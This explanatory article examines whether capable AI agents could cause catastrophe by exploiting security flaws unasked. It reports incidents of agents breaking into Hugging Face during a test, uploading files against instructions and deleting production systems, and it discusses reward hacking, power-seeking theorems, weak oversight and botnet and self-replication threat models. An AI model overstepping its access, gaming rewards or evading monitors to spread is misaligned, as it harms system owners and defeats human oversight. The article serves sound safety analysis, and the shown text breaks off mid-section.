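# Catastrophe from unsupervised AI agents that exploit security flaws

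## The scenario and the terms needed to follow it

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to pursue a goal over many steps. Some AI researchers and developers fear that very capable agents, running without any human who understands the consequences of what they do, could cause a catastrophe by finding and exploiting security flaws in computer systems. Versions of this scenario often assume agents that can do more than a large corporation can. In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was running agents in a test when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, although nobody had told them to. How large such an event could become and what would stop it are open questions.

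The scenario is a chain of five claims, and the catastrophe needs all of them:

1. Agents can find serious security flaws and use them.
2. They do so without anyone telling them to.
3. No human who understands the consequences is watching in time to step in.
4. The break-in spreads to many systems, or reaches one on which something vital depends.
5. Defenders fail to stop it before the harm is catastrophic.

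The probability of the whole chain is the probability of claim 1 multiplied by the probability of each later claim given the ones before it. For illustration, if each of these probabilities were 50%, the probability of the whole chain would be about 3%; if each were 90%, it would be 59%. The claims also depend on one another, since an agent skilled enough to find unknown flaws in well-defended systems is probably harder for people to follow and evict.

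Running an agent many times also raises the risk. If a single run has a chance *p* of completing the chain, the chance that at least one of *n* independent runs does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-million chance per run and ten million runs, that is close to certainty. Real runs are not independent, because developers can change the safeguards for every later run after a first serious failure. The overall risk therefore depends heavily on whether that first failure is small enough to learn from.

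### What an agent is and how training shapes it

Most agents are built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. The most capable general models at any given time are called frontier models. A language model on its own only produces text. An ordinary program turns it into an agent by giving it a goal and a list of tools. The model writes a command, the program runs it and returns the result, and the model then writes the next command. This loop continues until the model signals that the task is complete or the budget runs out. An agent can therefore act on anything its tools and permissions give it access to. One person can start hundreds of copies and read only their final reports.

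Developers train the model further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, many times. A grader, often another piece of software, gives each attempt a score, which serves as the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model so that steps like those in the high-scoring attempts become more likely. Because the score depends on the outcome, training also strengthens persistence and the habit of trying another approach when one fails, wherever these raise the score. Unless the grader can distinguish the approaches the designers intended from those they overlooked, training reinforces whichever ones score well. Scoring well by an unintended approach is called reward hacking.

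*OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, in The Indian Express, describes a similar case from October 2025. OpenAI was testing whether a model could cite publicly available data. The model could not find the information it needed, so it uploaded a file to a temporary file-hosting service and then tried to cite that file. This is roughly what one would expect from a model that had been rewarded for supplying a citation regardless of where it came from, though one incident cannot show which part of the training produced the behaviour.

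Developers usually run training and tests of this sort in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep what runs inside it away from other systems. If something outside the sandbox would raise the model's score, the model can earn more reward by breaking out to reach it, so a programming exercise, for example, can turn into a security problem.

Safety researchers distinguish a model's capability (what it can do when it tries) from its propensity (what it tends to do unprompted). Claim 1 is about capability and claim 2 is about propensity. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other, because a model might break into systems expertly when asked but never try otherwise, and a less skilled model might try often and fail.

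### How a break-in usually proceeds

The example is an invented accounting firm with sixty staff. Its network consists of a website where clients upload documents, sixty laptops, a shared file store, a server that controls everyone's login accounts, and backups.

A break-in may start with a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. For example, a flaw in the upload page could give an outsider control of the machine behind it. A working method of using the flaw is called an exploit. If the software's maker knows about the flaw, it has probably issued a patch, a software change that removes the flaw, and the firm is exposed only until it installs the patch. A flaw that the maker does not know about is called a zero-day, and no patch exists for it.

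The opening may also be a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves a right of access. Thieves might have stolen the password of an employee of the firm from another website where she had also used it. An intruder with that password needs no software flaw and appears to the firm's systems to be the employee.

The first machine an intruder gets into often holds little of value. The machine behind the upload page, for example, holds only some scanned receipts. How much further the intruder can get depends on what that machine can connect to and what people have left on it. If an administrator stored a password there, the intruder can use it to get into the file store, and perhaps from there into the server that controls all accounts. Security specialists call moving from machine to machine "lateral movement" and gaining more rights on a machine "privilege escalation".

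The last stage is the effect, when the intruder might copy the clients' tax records, lock the files and demand a ransom, redirect payments or delete the backups. Much of the harm happens at this stage, so the firm has some time between first access and the effect to notice the intruder and cut off access.

Even a total loss would ruin the firm and hurt its clients but do little harm beyond that. For claim 4 to hold, the attack has to spread beyond the firm or start somewhere more important. It could spread through a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they already trust. An intruder who controlled the maker of the firm's accounting program could put harmful code into an update, and every customer would install it. Hijacked computers can also join a botnet, a network of such machines under one controller, which provides computing power and new starting points for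 further attacks. The same steps used to break into an accounting firm can also work against a hospital or an electricity company, where the harm would be far greater. To measure how far an attacker gets without endangering anyone, researchers build a cyber range, a simulated network much like the invented one here.

Suppose an employee of the firm asks an AI agent to reconcile a client's accounts by Friday. The file store denies the agent access to one folder. The agent comes across the administrator's stored password, uses it to read the folder, and delivers correct accounts. Nobody asked it to break in, and perhaps nobody will notice that it did, but it has gone through the same stages as a thief: obtaining a credential, gaining access it was not supposed to have, and causing an effect.

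This example requires no great skill, but claim 1 requires much more. OpenAI uses the label "Critical" for the top level of cyber capability, and first applied it on 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, to its model Astra. The label means that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws and turn them into exploits across many well-defended systems, with no person directing the individual steps. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, also has a middle tier for models that automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or that automate the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. The accounting firm would be in danger well below the top tier, but a national payment system hopefully would not. Both tiers describe capability, and neither is evidence that a model would attack anything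 unasked.

### Who is watching

Claim 3 can hold because nobody is monitoring the agent. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke out. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. Detectors check every token, the small unit of text in which a model works, and aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This adds roughly 20% to the computing cost. Half an hour is fast for a security team, but an agent can issue many commands in that time, so whether an alert comes "in time" depends on how much the intruder has to do between first gaining access and causing harm.

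People may also be nominally in charge but no longer paying attention. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 specialists in fields from AI security to digital investigation about how outsiders might detect AI systems beyond human control. They concluded that as agents prove useful, operators review the output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and hand over decisions they never meant to. This is expert judgement, and they did not measure how fast oversight weakens. Their conclusion implies that a good record in an agent's first months could make claim 3 more likely.

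The remaining possibility is that someone watches closely but cannot make sense of what they see. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman raised this possibility in a post of 30 November 2026. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports their warning that even a system built to act on human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. They want developers to agree on limits, the first of which would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour. The warning is about future systems, and it comes from a company that wants the same limits to apply to its rivals. It still shows why claim 3 specifies a human "who understands the consequences", since a person who approves each command without understanding where the commands lead provides very little protection.

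### Misuse, accidents and takeover

Misuse is when a person intentionally uses an AI system to do harm. The Frontier Governance Framework treats cyber offence mainly as misuse, in which AI lowers barriers for malicious actors or increases what an attack can achieve. In the scenario here, nobody intends the break-in. This matters in practice because a developer can close a criminal's account, but there is no such account to close when the agents are running in the developer's own test. The distinction is less clear when a person asks for one harm and gets another. A thief might tell an agent to steal the accounting firm's client list, and the agent might compromise the firm's software supplier because that route is easier. The theft is misuse, but no human chose the damage to the supplier's other customers.

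Ordinary software accidents happen when a program carries out faulty instructions. Agents, unlike ordinary programs, look for ways around obstacles, which makes some recent failures hard to classify. According to Bollinger and colleagues, an agent at Amazon's cloud business AWS was given a routine bug-fixing task in December 2025 and deleted and rebuilt the live production environment, causing a 13-hour outage. On that account, the agent did not exploit a security flaw or break into anything, and the failure resembles that of an engineer with too many permissions. The Indian Express described another case, from April 2026, in which OpenAI gave a group of agents a workbook to complete together using only local files. When they had trouble passing files to one another, one agent uploaded them to the public internet and shared the link with the others. That agent did not hack anything either,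 but it crossed a limit in its instructions to get the task done, which is the propensity that claim 2 describes.

A deliberate takeover is at the other end. Bollinger and colleagues use the term "power-seeking agent" for one that escapes the environment where it started and acquires resources on its own. They contrast it with an agent that an institution has legitimately deployed but that exceeds its intended limits. In June 2026 they judged that current systems had not fully demonstrated the abilities a power-seeking agent needs, whereas the deployed agent needs only abilities that already exist. The five-claim scenario can begin with either kind of agent. An agent that takes over other people's computers to finish a calculation sooner may leave investigators the same traces as one that does so to secure its own survival. Motive may matter more later, when someone tries to shut the agent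 down.

Safety researchers use the term loss of control for AI systems operating outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. This can happen because people gradually give up control, because a system actively undermines it, or even because someone freely chooses to release a highly autonomous agent. OpenAI defines the term more broadly, as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its definition includes a model that evades the controls of its developer or user, and conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Breaking into a computer is not on the list of crimes, though an agent that escaped its sandbox to do so would presumably count as evading controls. Suppose that an agent escapes a test and enters another company's servers, and engineers switch it off two days later. This is loss of control under OpenAI's definition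 but not under the stricter one, since the engineers had a way to end it and used it. The stricter definition is better for judging the scenario because it distinguishes a short escape from one that nobody can end.

### How much harm makes a catastrophe

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* to decide which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. Version 2, from April 2025, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which, as Constantin noted, dates from December 2023. Two weeks later, the company still used the framework to classify Astra.

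OpenAI also uses a much lower threshold in its Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026). The systemic risks it lists include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's financial threshold is at least 200 times as high. OpenAI explains that the Frontier Governance Framework exists to satisfy the law, while the Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach to the gravest risks and may therefore define catastrophe differently.

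The two definitions differ in wording as well as in numbers. The legal definition's phrase "materially contributes" covers a model that did only part of the work. Its requirement of "a single incident" excludes a year of small break-ins at thousands of accounting firms, even if together they cost more than $1 billion. The Preparedness Framework's definition has no such requirement. A cyberattack that cost $10 billion and killed nobody would be a catastrophe under the legal definition but would fall far short of the Preparedness Framework's.

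The higher threshold suits claim 5 better, since the scenario is about harm too large for a society to absorb quickly. The lower one marks a very serious incident, in which the later steps of the chain clearly hold. Neither threshold measures loss of control. Agents could persist for years on hijacked machines that nobody manages to clean, yet do too little damage to reach either threshold. A single break-in could also kill thousands of people in an afternoon, even if every agent were switched off by evening.

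## Arguments that capable agents would break into systems unasked

Two arguments support claim 2, that agents break into systems without anyone telling them to. The first is that an agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more access, more computing power and less risk of shutdown, and breaking into systems can help it get these. The second is that if a developer rewards success by any route during training, an agent can learn to exploit security flaws to succeed. The two arguments lead to different predictions about how often break-ins happen and how large they get.

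### Different goals, same means

The argument from goals predates today's language models. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, among other "drives", unless someone explicitly counteracted these tendencies.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. According to the thesis, some instrumental goals make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. If so, greater intelligence does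 not by itself make an agent care about the people it affects.

An agent that reconciles accounts and an agent that designs bridges have different final goals, but both would finish sooner with an administrator's password and a few hundred extra computers, and neither can finish if somebody switches it off. Both could therefore have a reason to break into systems without being hostile to anyone.

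Benson-Tilsen and Soares built an early mathematical model of this in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. As Thorstad (2024) describes it in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the model divides a universe into regions, and a superintelligent agent moves resources between them to maximise the total value it assigns to them. The agent is willing to drain a region to which it is indifferent, and it strictly prefers to do so if it can get more value from the resources elsewhere. Other people's computers could be such a region. If an agent's goal gives no weight to what the owners use them for, only practical obstacles would keep the agent from taking them.

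### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a more general result about Markov decision processes in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. A Markov decision process consists of possible situations, or states, and actions that lead from each state to further states with fixed probabilities. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns at least as much reward as any other.

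A simplified version of their example has a single decision:

```
START --- accept shutdown ---> OFF
  |
  +------ keep running ------> A, B or C
```

The agent stays forever in whichever end state it reaches, so in the long run only the reward of that state matters. There are 24 ways to distribute the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 among the four end states. OFF gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and in the other 18, or three-quarters, the optimal policy is to keep running. The agent avoids shutdown in those cases without having been given a survival instinct, because shutdown is only one of four possible end states.

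The proof swaps the rewards of OFF and A, which turns any reward function that makes OFF the best end state into one that makes A the best. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has its own counterpart that favours staying on, so shutdown can be best for at most half of all reward functions. The full theorem covers larger graphs. Roughly, if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another set, then under at least half of the ways of shuffling the rewards, an agent that maximises its average reward does at least as well by ending up in the larger set.

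In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) used several swaps at once to raise the guarantee for the original example from half to three-quarters. The tendency becomes stronger as the number of alternatives to shutdown increases. They suggested that in the video game Pac-Man, dying immediately is optimal for perhaps only one reward function in a million.

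Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by taking how well an agent could do from a given state and averaging that over many reward functions. If the reward of each end state is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that can reach only one end state gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between two gets 2/3, and one that can choose among *n* gets *n*/(*n* + 1).

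The same measure can describe an escape from a sandbox. Suppose that an agent can reach two end states inside the sandbox and nine outside it, and that a failed escape leads to shutdown. Staying is worth 0.67 on average. Escaping is worth 0.9 on average if it works and 0.5 if it fails, so it is the better choice if the chance of failure is below about 58%. If the agent earned reward only for finished work, shutdown would be worth nothing, and the chance of failure would have to be below about 26%. The numbers are invented, but they show that the incentive to escape depends on how much the agent could gain outside and how likely it is to fail.

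Gaining power can also divert an agent from its goal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one direction offers more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal for only a third of reward functions. An optimal agent therefore does not necessarily seek power, and whether optimal agents tend to do so depends on the structure of the environment.

### Whether the theorem applies to trained models

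Turner and colleagues say that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. Their theorem covers optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. In most real tasks the agent sees only part of its environment, and trained policies are rarely optimal. Developers also try to choose good reward functions rather than picking them at random. Turner and colleagues still expected their main conclusions to generalise, and Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies.

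Turner later changed his mind. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he described both of his papers on the subject as "irrelevant counting arguments". He objects that counting how many possible functions have a property does not show which function training will find. He borrows an example from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in which a neural network trained on a sample of four-digit addition problems learns to add. Only a tiny share of the functions that fit the sample perfectly get even half of the remaining problems right, so a counting argument would have predicted that the network would memorise the sample and fail on everything else.

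Turner also rejects the idea that training produces a system that seeks reward. He says that in current methods, reward controls how strongly each attempt changes the numbers inside the model, and that this does not make reward the model's goal.

His essay explicitly excludes training meant to make a model agentic. He still worries that people will turn models into agents and instruct them to complete large projects. In the comments, a reader asked about training a powerful reasoning model for an extremely long time on the outcomes of its actions. The reply was that this "could be a very bad idea", because training for agency may well produce agency. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train agents on long tasks, so the essay's optimism probably applies to less of their work than it did in 2024.

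Philosophers have disputed a different part of the argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would be useful for many goals, but points out that this does not mean agents will pursue it, let alone to the point of catastrophe. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

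Claim 2 requires much less than the catastrophic pursuit of power that Thorstad doubts, because the agent only has to break into one system and need not seek control over anyone. The bank example is still a fair objection, since an agent that cared enough about other people's property would not use a stolen password. As evidence that models may have such moral limits, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model recognises an outrageous plan when asked about it, but it is weaker evidence about what an agent would do if it came across a password hundreds of steps into a task, when nobody had raised a moral question.

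In the 2024 paper, Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, and that some of the threats they describe have simple technical fixes. For example, developers can penalise break-ins during training or disconnect the agent from the internet. So the theorems describe what happens if nobody takes precautions, and the risk depends on how well the precautions work.

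The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow studied what follows if an agent's desires are random. According to Thorstad, his results support only three general tendencies: to keep options open, to preserve current goals and to leave less to chance. In a comment on a draft of his paper, Gallow noted that two of these conflict when an agent could seek power. Gaining power gives the agent more choices later but also leaves more to chance, and he did not know which effect would be stronger. A break-in can likewise give an agent many new options, but it can also fail and get the agent shut down.

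Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a more favourable conclusion. He finds some truth in the thesis that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but shows that we often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. For example, whether a payroll database or a mail server gives an agent more power depends on what it is trying to do. Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. This limits its use for claim 2, because an agent making its first break-in is usually far from that position. Instrumental convergence is a reason to take unprompted break-ins seriously, but we cannot use it to estimate how often they will happen.

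### How reward hacking can turn into computer hacking

The argument from training depends only on break-ins sometimes earning reward during training, so it applies even if a model has no long-term goals and does not care about reward.

The basic problem appears in very simple systems. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing fewer unwatered tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. An agent with a command line and the task of getting a program through a set of tests might similarly exploit a security flaw to change the tests or read the answers from another machine, instead of repairing the program.

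Suppose honest attempts at a hard task succeed 2% of the time, while attempts that exploit a flaw succeed 30% of the time. At first, the model tries the flaw in 1% of its attempts. In 10,000 attempts, there would be about 198 honest successes and 30 through the flaw, so the flaw would account for 13% of the rewarded attempts. If each new version of the model copied the previous version's mix of rewarded attempts, the next version would try the flaw 13% of the time, the one after that 69%, and the one after that 97%. Real training is less tidy and usually more gradual, but it also shifts the model toward exploiting the flaw.

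How strongly training favors exploiting the flaw depends on how hard the task is to complete honestly. If honest attempts succeeded 90% of the time, the share of attempts that exploit the flaw would fall from 1% to 0.3% after one round. Tasks that are very hard or impossible to complete honestly are therefore the most likely to teach a model to break in. The model also has to find the flaw at least once, since training cannot reinforce something that never happens. Reward hacking could therefore become more dangerous as models get better at hacking, because they could find flaws that a weak model never would.

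Developers can withhold reward from break-ins they detect. In the example with the 2% success rate, they would have to catch more than 93% of successful break-ins to stop training from making the agent exploit the flaw more often. Training would still reinforce the break-ins they missed.

A model might learn from this only to exploit one flaw in one training environment, which would be harmless elsewhere, or it might learn to look for a way around whatever is blocking a task. Training has had unintended effects in new settings before. Thorstad mentions an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys, which also acquired the goal of collecting keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He doubts that a model trained on most of human knowledge would make such a crude mistake. But an agent that breaks in to finish a task may fully understand what its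 user wanted, so better understanding does not necessarily solve the problem.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, object that a badly behaved system would fail before it could cause a catastrophe. An AI system has to work reliably in less important settings before anyone trusts it with important decisions, and they argue that a system that pursued its instructions without common sense would fail in those settings. This argument is strong for deployment but weaker for break-ins during training and testing, because an agent with a route to the internet can do damage before anyone decides whether to deploy it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The argument also depends on people noticing the early failures, and they may mistake a successful break-in for a successful task.

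If reward hacking is the cause, a break-in should usually end when the agent has what it needs for the task. Instrumental convergence predicts that the agent would keep what it gained and resist shutdown, because access and survival remain useful afterwards. Reward hacking could also lead to open-ended break-ins if the task has no natural end, such as making a calculation as fast as possible. The difference between the two causes matters for claim 4.

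### What "smarter than a large corporation" means

People sometimes compare very capable AI systems to corporations, which are already more capable than any individual. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, Katja Grace uses this comparison to argue against alarm. She observes that corporations are powerful and goal-directed, seek power, and have goals that do not exactly match human goals. They cause problems, but so far people and institutions have been able to deal with them.

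Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, replies in *Corporations vs. superintelligences* that corporations are superhuman only at work they can divide among many people. An aircraft maker designs a better aircraft than any one engineer could. But a corporation that had to play chess could do little better than choose its best player. In 1999, the world champion Garry Kasparov won a game against tens of thousands of people who voted on each move.

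Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three ways a system could be far more capable than people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds anything that exists today. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks much better. A corporation has some of the collective advantage but very little of the other two.

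Finding security flaws does not necessarily require better thinking than that of the best human specialists, because much of the search can be split up. Suppose a software system has 50 million lines of code and a specialist can review 200 lines an hour. One person would need about 140 working years to read all of it. Ten thousand copies of a model, each reading ten times as fast, would need two and a half hours. They would miss flaws that depend on how distant parts of the system interact, because that part of the search is hard to divide.

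Copies of a model have advantages over a corporation's employees. The operator can start thousands of them within minutes, without hiring or training anyone, and each is as skilled as the best one. They do not get tired, and an improvement to the model reaches every copy at once. They can exchange findings without meetings or rivalries between departments.

But copies of an agent lack things that any company has. They have no bodies, so they cannot visit a building or replace a disk. They have no legal identity, so they cannot sign a contract or open a bank account unless they deceive someone or find a person willing to help. Many lose track of earlier work when a run ends. They also depend on expensive computers, usually in a few data centres, where an operator who notices the problem can stop all of them at once.

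The lack of variety among copies of a model could be a weakness or a danger. A corporation that plans a crime has to find employees who will go along with it, and any of them may refuse or call the police. But if one copy of a model is willing to break into a system, most of the others probably are too. This is one reason Grace's comparison with corporations is less reassuring than it seems. Corporations are partly under human control because humans do their work.

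### How many attempts change the odds

The chance that at least one of *n* independent tries gets in is again 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is now the chance that a single try succeeds. If *p* = 0.001, the chance of getting in is about 10% after 100 tries, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000.

Tries by copies of one model are not independent, and the result can be much higher or lower. All the cases in this table start from the same average chance of 0.001 per try:

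| Assumption | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tries | 10% | 63% |
| Three hurdles, with shared findings | 99.8% | nearly 100% |
| Even chance of a common blind spot | 9% | 43% |
| Each try has a 1% chance of alerting defenders, who stop all further tries | 6% | 9% |

In the second row, an agent must pass three hurdles to get in, with a one-in-ten chance of passing each. An agent working alone has to pass all three in a single try. If agents share their findings, each new try starts from the furthest point any agent has reached, and 100 tries are almost always enough even if each try covers only one hurdle. This works only if the tries happen one after another and earlier findings stay useful.

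The third row assumes a 50% chance that the model cannot find the one available way in, in which case every copy fails. Otherwise, each try has a 0.002 chance of succeeding, so the average is still 0.001. But no number of tries can raise the overall chance of success above 50%. A company with a thousand different specialists is less likely to have this problem, and an operator could reduce it by mixing several models.

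Detection limits the intruders' odds even more. In the last row, each try is ten times as likely to alert the defenders as to succeed, so the intruders win about one time in eleven, however many agents they have. This limit holds only if the defenders can stop every agent after the first alert. If they block one agent and leave the rest running, the odds move back towards those in the first row.

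The formula applies to how often an agent tries to break in as well as to how skilled it is. If an agent looks for a way to break in during one run in 10,000, a developer who tested it in 1,000 runs would have a 90% chance of seeing no attempts. With a million runs a day, there would be about 100 attempts daily.

### Why people may not understand what agents are doing

Claim 3 is also more likely when there are many agents. A company with 1,000 agents that each take one step every ten seconds would have 8.64 million steps to check each day. An employee who spends 30 seconds on each step can check 960 in an eight-hour day, so the company would need 9,000 employees to check them all. No company would pay for this, since the point of using agents is to save labour.

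Automatic detectors such as OpenAI's can pick out suspicious steps for people to check. But a detector that is itself a language model may have the same blind spots as the agents.

Supervising agents also takes expertise that people may lack. A manager who asks an agent to reduce the company's computing costs may not know whether a change to access settings is routine or dangerous. A specialist could tell, but the company may have fewer specialists once agents do their work. People may then judge agents by results they can measure, such as lower costs, and no longer know how the agents achieved them.

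*What failure looks like*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), describes how this could happen across a whole society. In the first part, AI systems become very good at achieving whatever people can measure, while goals that are hard to measure fall behind. People gradually lose the ability to understand or correct what is happening. In the second part, training produces some systems that seek influence, because behaving well is a good way to gain it. They cooperate until a crisis, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, makes many automated systems fail at once. Christiano offers this as a plausible story and does not derive it from data. The second part assumes something like instrumental convergence and shares its weaknesses, while the first assumes only the ordinary tendency to reward what is easy to measure.

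None of this makes claim 3 inevitable, because people do not have to check every step. If the company in the example lets its agents work freely on their own files and requires approval only for steps that reach another system, perhaps one step in 10,000 needs a human decision. That is 864 steps a day, which one attentive employee could just about handle. This arrangement depends on the barrier between the agents and other systems, because an agent that finds a flaw in the barrier can get past it without requesting approval.

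## How a break-in could grow into a catastrophe

An agent that gets past the barrier around it may at first control only one more computer than it should. For claim 4 to hold, the break-in has to spread to many systems or reach one that something vital depends on. Published accounts describe four ways this could happen. Agents could spread across hijacked machines, disable software that much of the economy uses, take over their own developer's computers, or reach the controls of physical systems such as power grids.

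### Agents that spread from machine to machine

The best-known forecast of this kind comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei (2026) started from the Hugging Face break-in. He worried that in 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), a swarm of more capable but equally misaligned agents could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not say that this would happen. Damage on that scale would reach the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm.

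He also gave few details of how it would happen, as Sabin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, told Sabin that the more useful question is what "take over" means in practice. Taken literally, the claim is hard to believe. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Columbia University computer scientist Vishal Misra explains that the internet consists of many networks, joined by millions of routers from different makers with different operating systems. It has no central switch, and its designers meant it to survive the loss of any part. But agents could cause enormous damage without controlling all of it, so this objection weakens the claim about the "entire" internet more than it weakens the dollar figure.

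METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a threat model of "rogue replication" in 2024. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that draws on METR's work, lists what an agent would have to do: earn money, acquire computing power, install and maintain copies of itself on new systems, and adapt when conditions or security measures change. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar threat models, and *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) notes that self-replication was a core ability in all of them. Past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies also tracked self-replication. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports experiments on part of this threat model, in which models copy themselves by hacking.

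*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a fictional company whose safety team finds in January 2027 that its model Agent-2 could probably survive an escape. Agent-2 could hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection, though the team does not know whether it would try to.

*GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* describes how such an escape might begin. A user leaves a model running for several weeks to gather information. The model's own earlier output reinforces the habit until the drive to acquire information overrides its safety training. More computing power would help, so it breaks into machines to run more copies of itself. The largest data centres are too well defended, but it gets enough chips for thousands of copies from smaller data centres or botnets. The scenario assumes that the model develops this drive and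 has the skill to hack, and it is mainly useful for showing what the agents would need next.

The agents need suitable computers to run on. An ordinary botnet program uses almost none of the infected computer's power, but a frontier model needs specialised chips. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, told Sabin that the need for models and computing power is "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". Companies that sell access to their models can monitor attackers and cut them off. They can't do this when anyone can download the model, but somebody still has to supply the computers.

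In Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with technological risks, describes how an agent could prevent its original developer from shutting it down. The agent could arrange to run on a cloud company's hardware and either pay for it or let an unwitting customer pay.

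Renting the chips might not be prohibitively expensive. At $3 an hour per chip, a server with eight chips costs about $210,000 a year. A hundred such servers cost $21 million a year, slightly less than the $22 million ransom that the American health-payments company Change Healthcare paid criminals in 2024. An agent would also have to receive the money, pass the cloud company's checks on customers and keep its model running after somebody starts looking for it, and people would have a chance to stop it at each step.

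### Could hijacked home computers run a frontier model?

An agent that hijacks computers does not have to rent them, but most computers have too little memory to run a frontier model. A model's parameters, the numbers inside it, have to fit into the memory of the chips that run it. Developers rarely publish the size of their frontier models, so assume a round figure of one trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 1,000 gigabytes. A powerful graphics card for home use has 24 gigabytes, so a single copy of the model needs at least 42 cards.

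Few home computers have such a card. If 1% of the machines in a botnet of a million had one, the botnet would have 10,000 cards, enough to run 238 copies. Running thousands of copies, as in *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives*, would require a much larger botnet or better hardware.

The copies would also be slow. Suppose each of the 42 computers holds one slice of the model. To produce a token, the computers have to work one after another, each passing its result to the next over the internet. If each transfer takes 30 milliseconds, a token takes about 1.3 seconds, even if the calculations take no time. An agent that writes 500 tokens for each step would need more than ten minutes per step, and a task of 1,000 steps would take a week. The computers could work on many tasks in parallel, so the network as a whole would get through work faster than any one agent in it.

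Home computers are also unreliable, because people switch them off. If each has a 95% chance of staying on for the next hour, the chance that all 42 stay on is 12%. The agents would need spare computers for every slice and a way to replace missing ones quickly.

This arrangement therefore seems a poor way to run a frontier model. A single data-centre server with eight chips of 141 gigabytes each could hold the whole model and avoid most of these problems. A smaller model could also avoid them. One with 30 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on one home graphics card. It would be less capable, but *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* points out that small downloadable models are improving quickly, and that a capable agent might replace its own model with a smaller one.

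The agents could also keep the model on a few servers and use the hijacked computers only to carry out simple commands. Amodei's botnet could work this way. Such a botnet would be cheaper to run and could spread faster, but defenders who found the servers could cut it off from the model.

### How fast it could spread

Slammer, the worm that caused the fastest outbreak on record, had no intelligence. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer. On 25 January 2003, Slammer infected at least 75,000 servers through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. David Moore, Vern Paxson and colleagues found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds.

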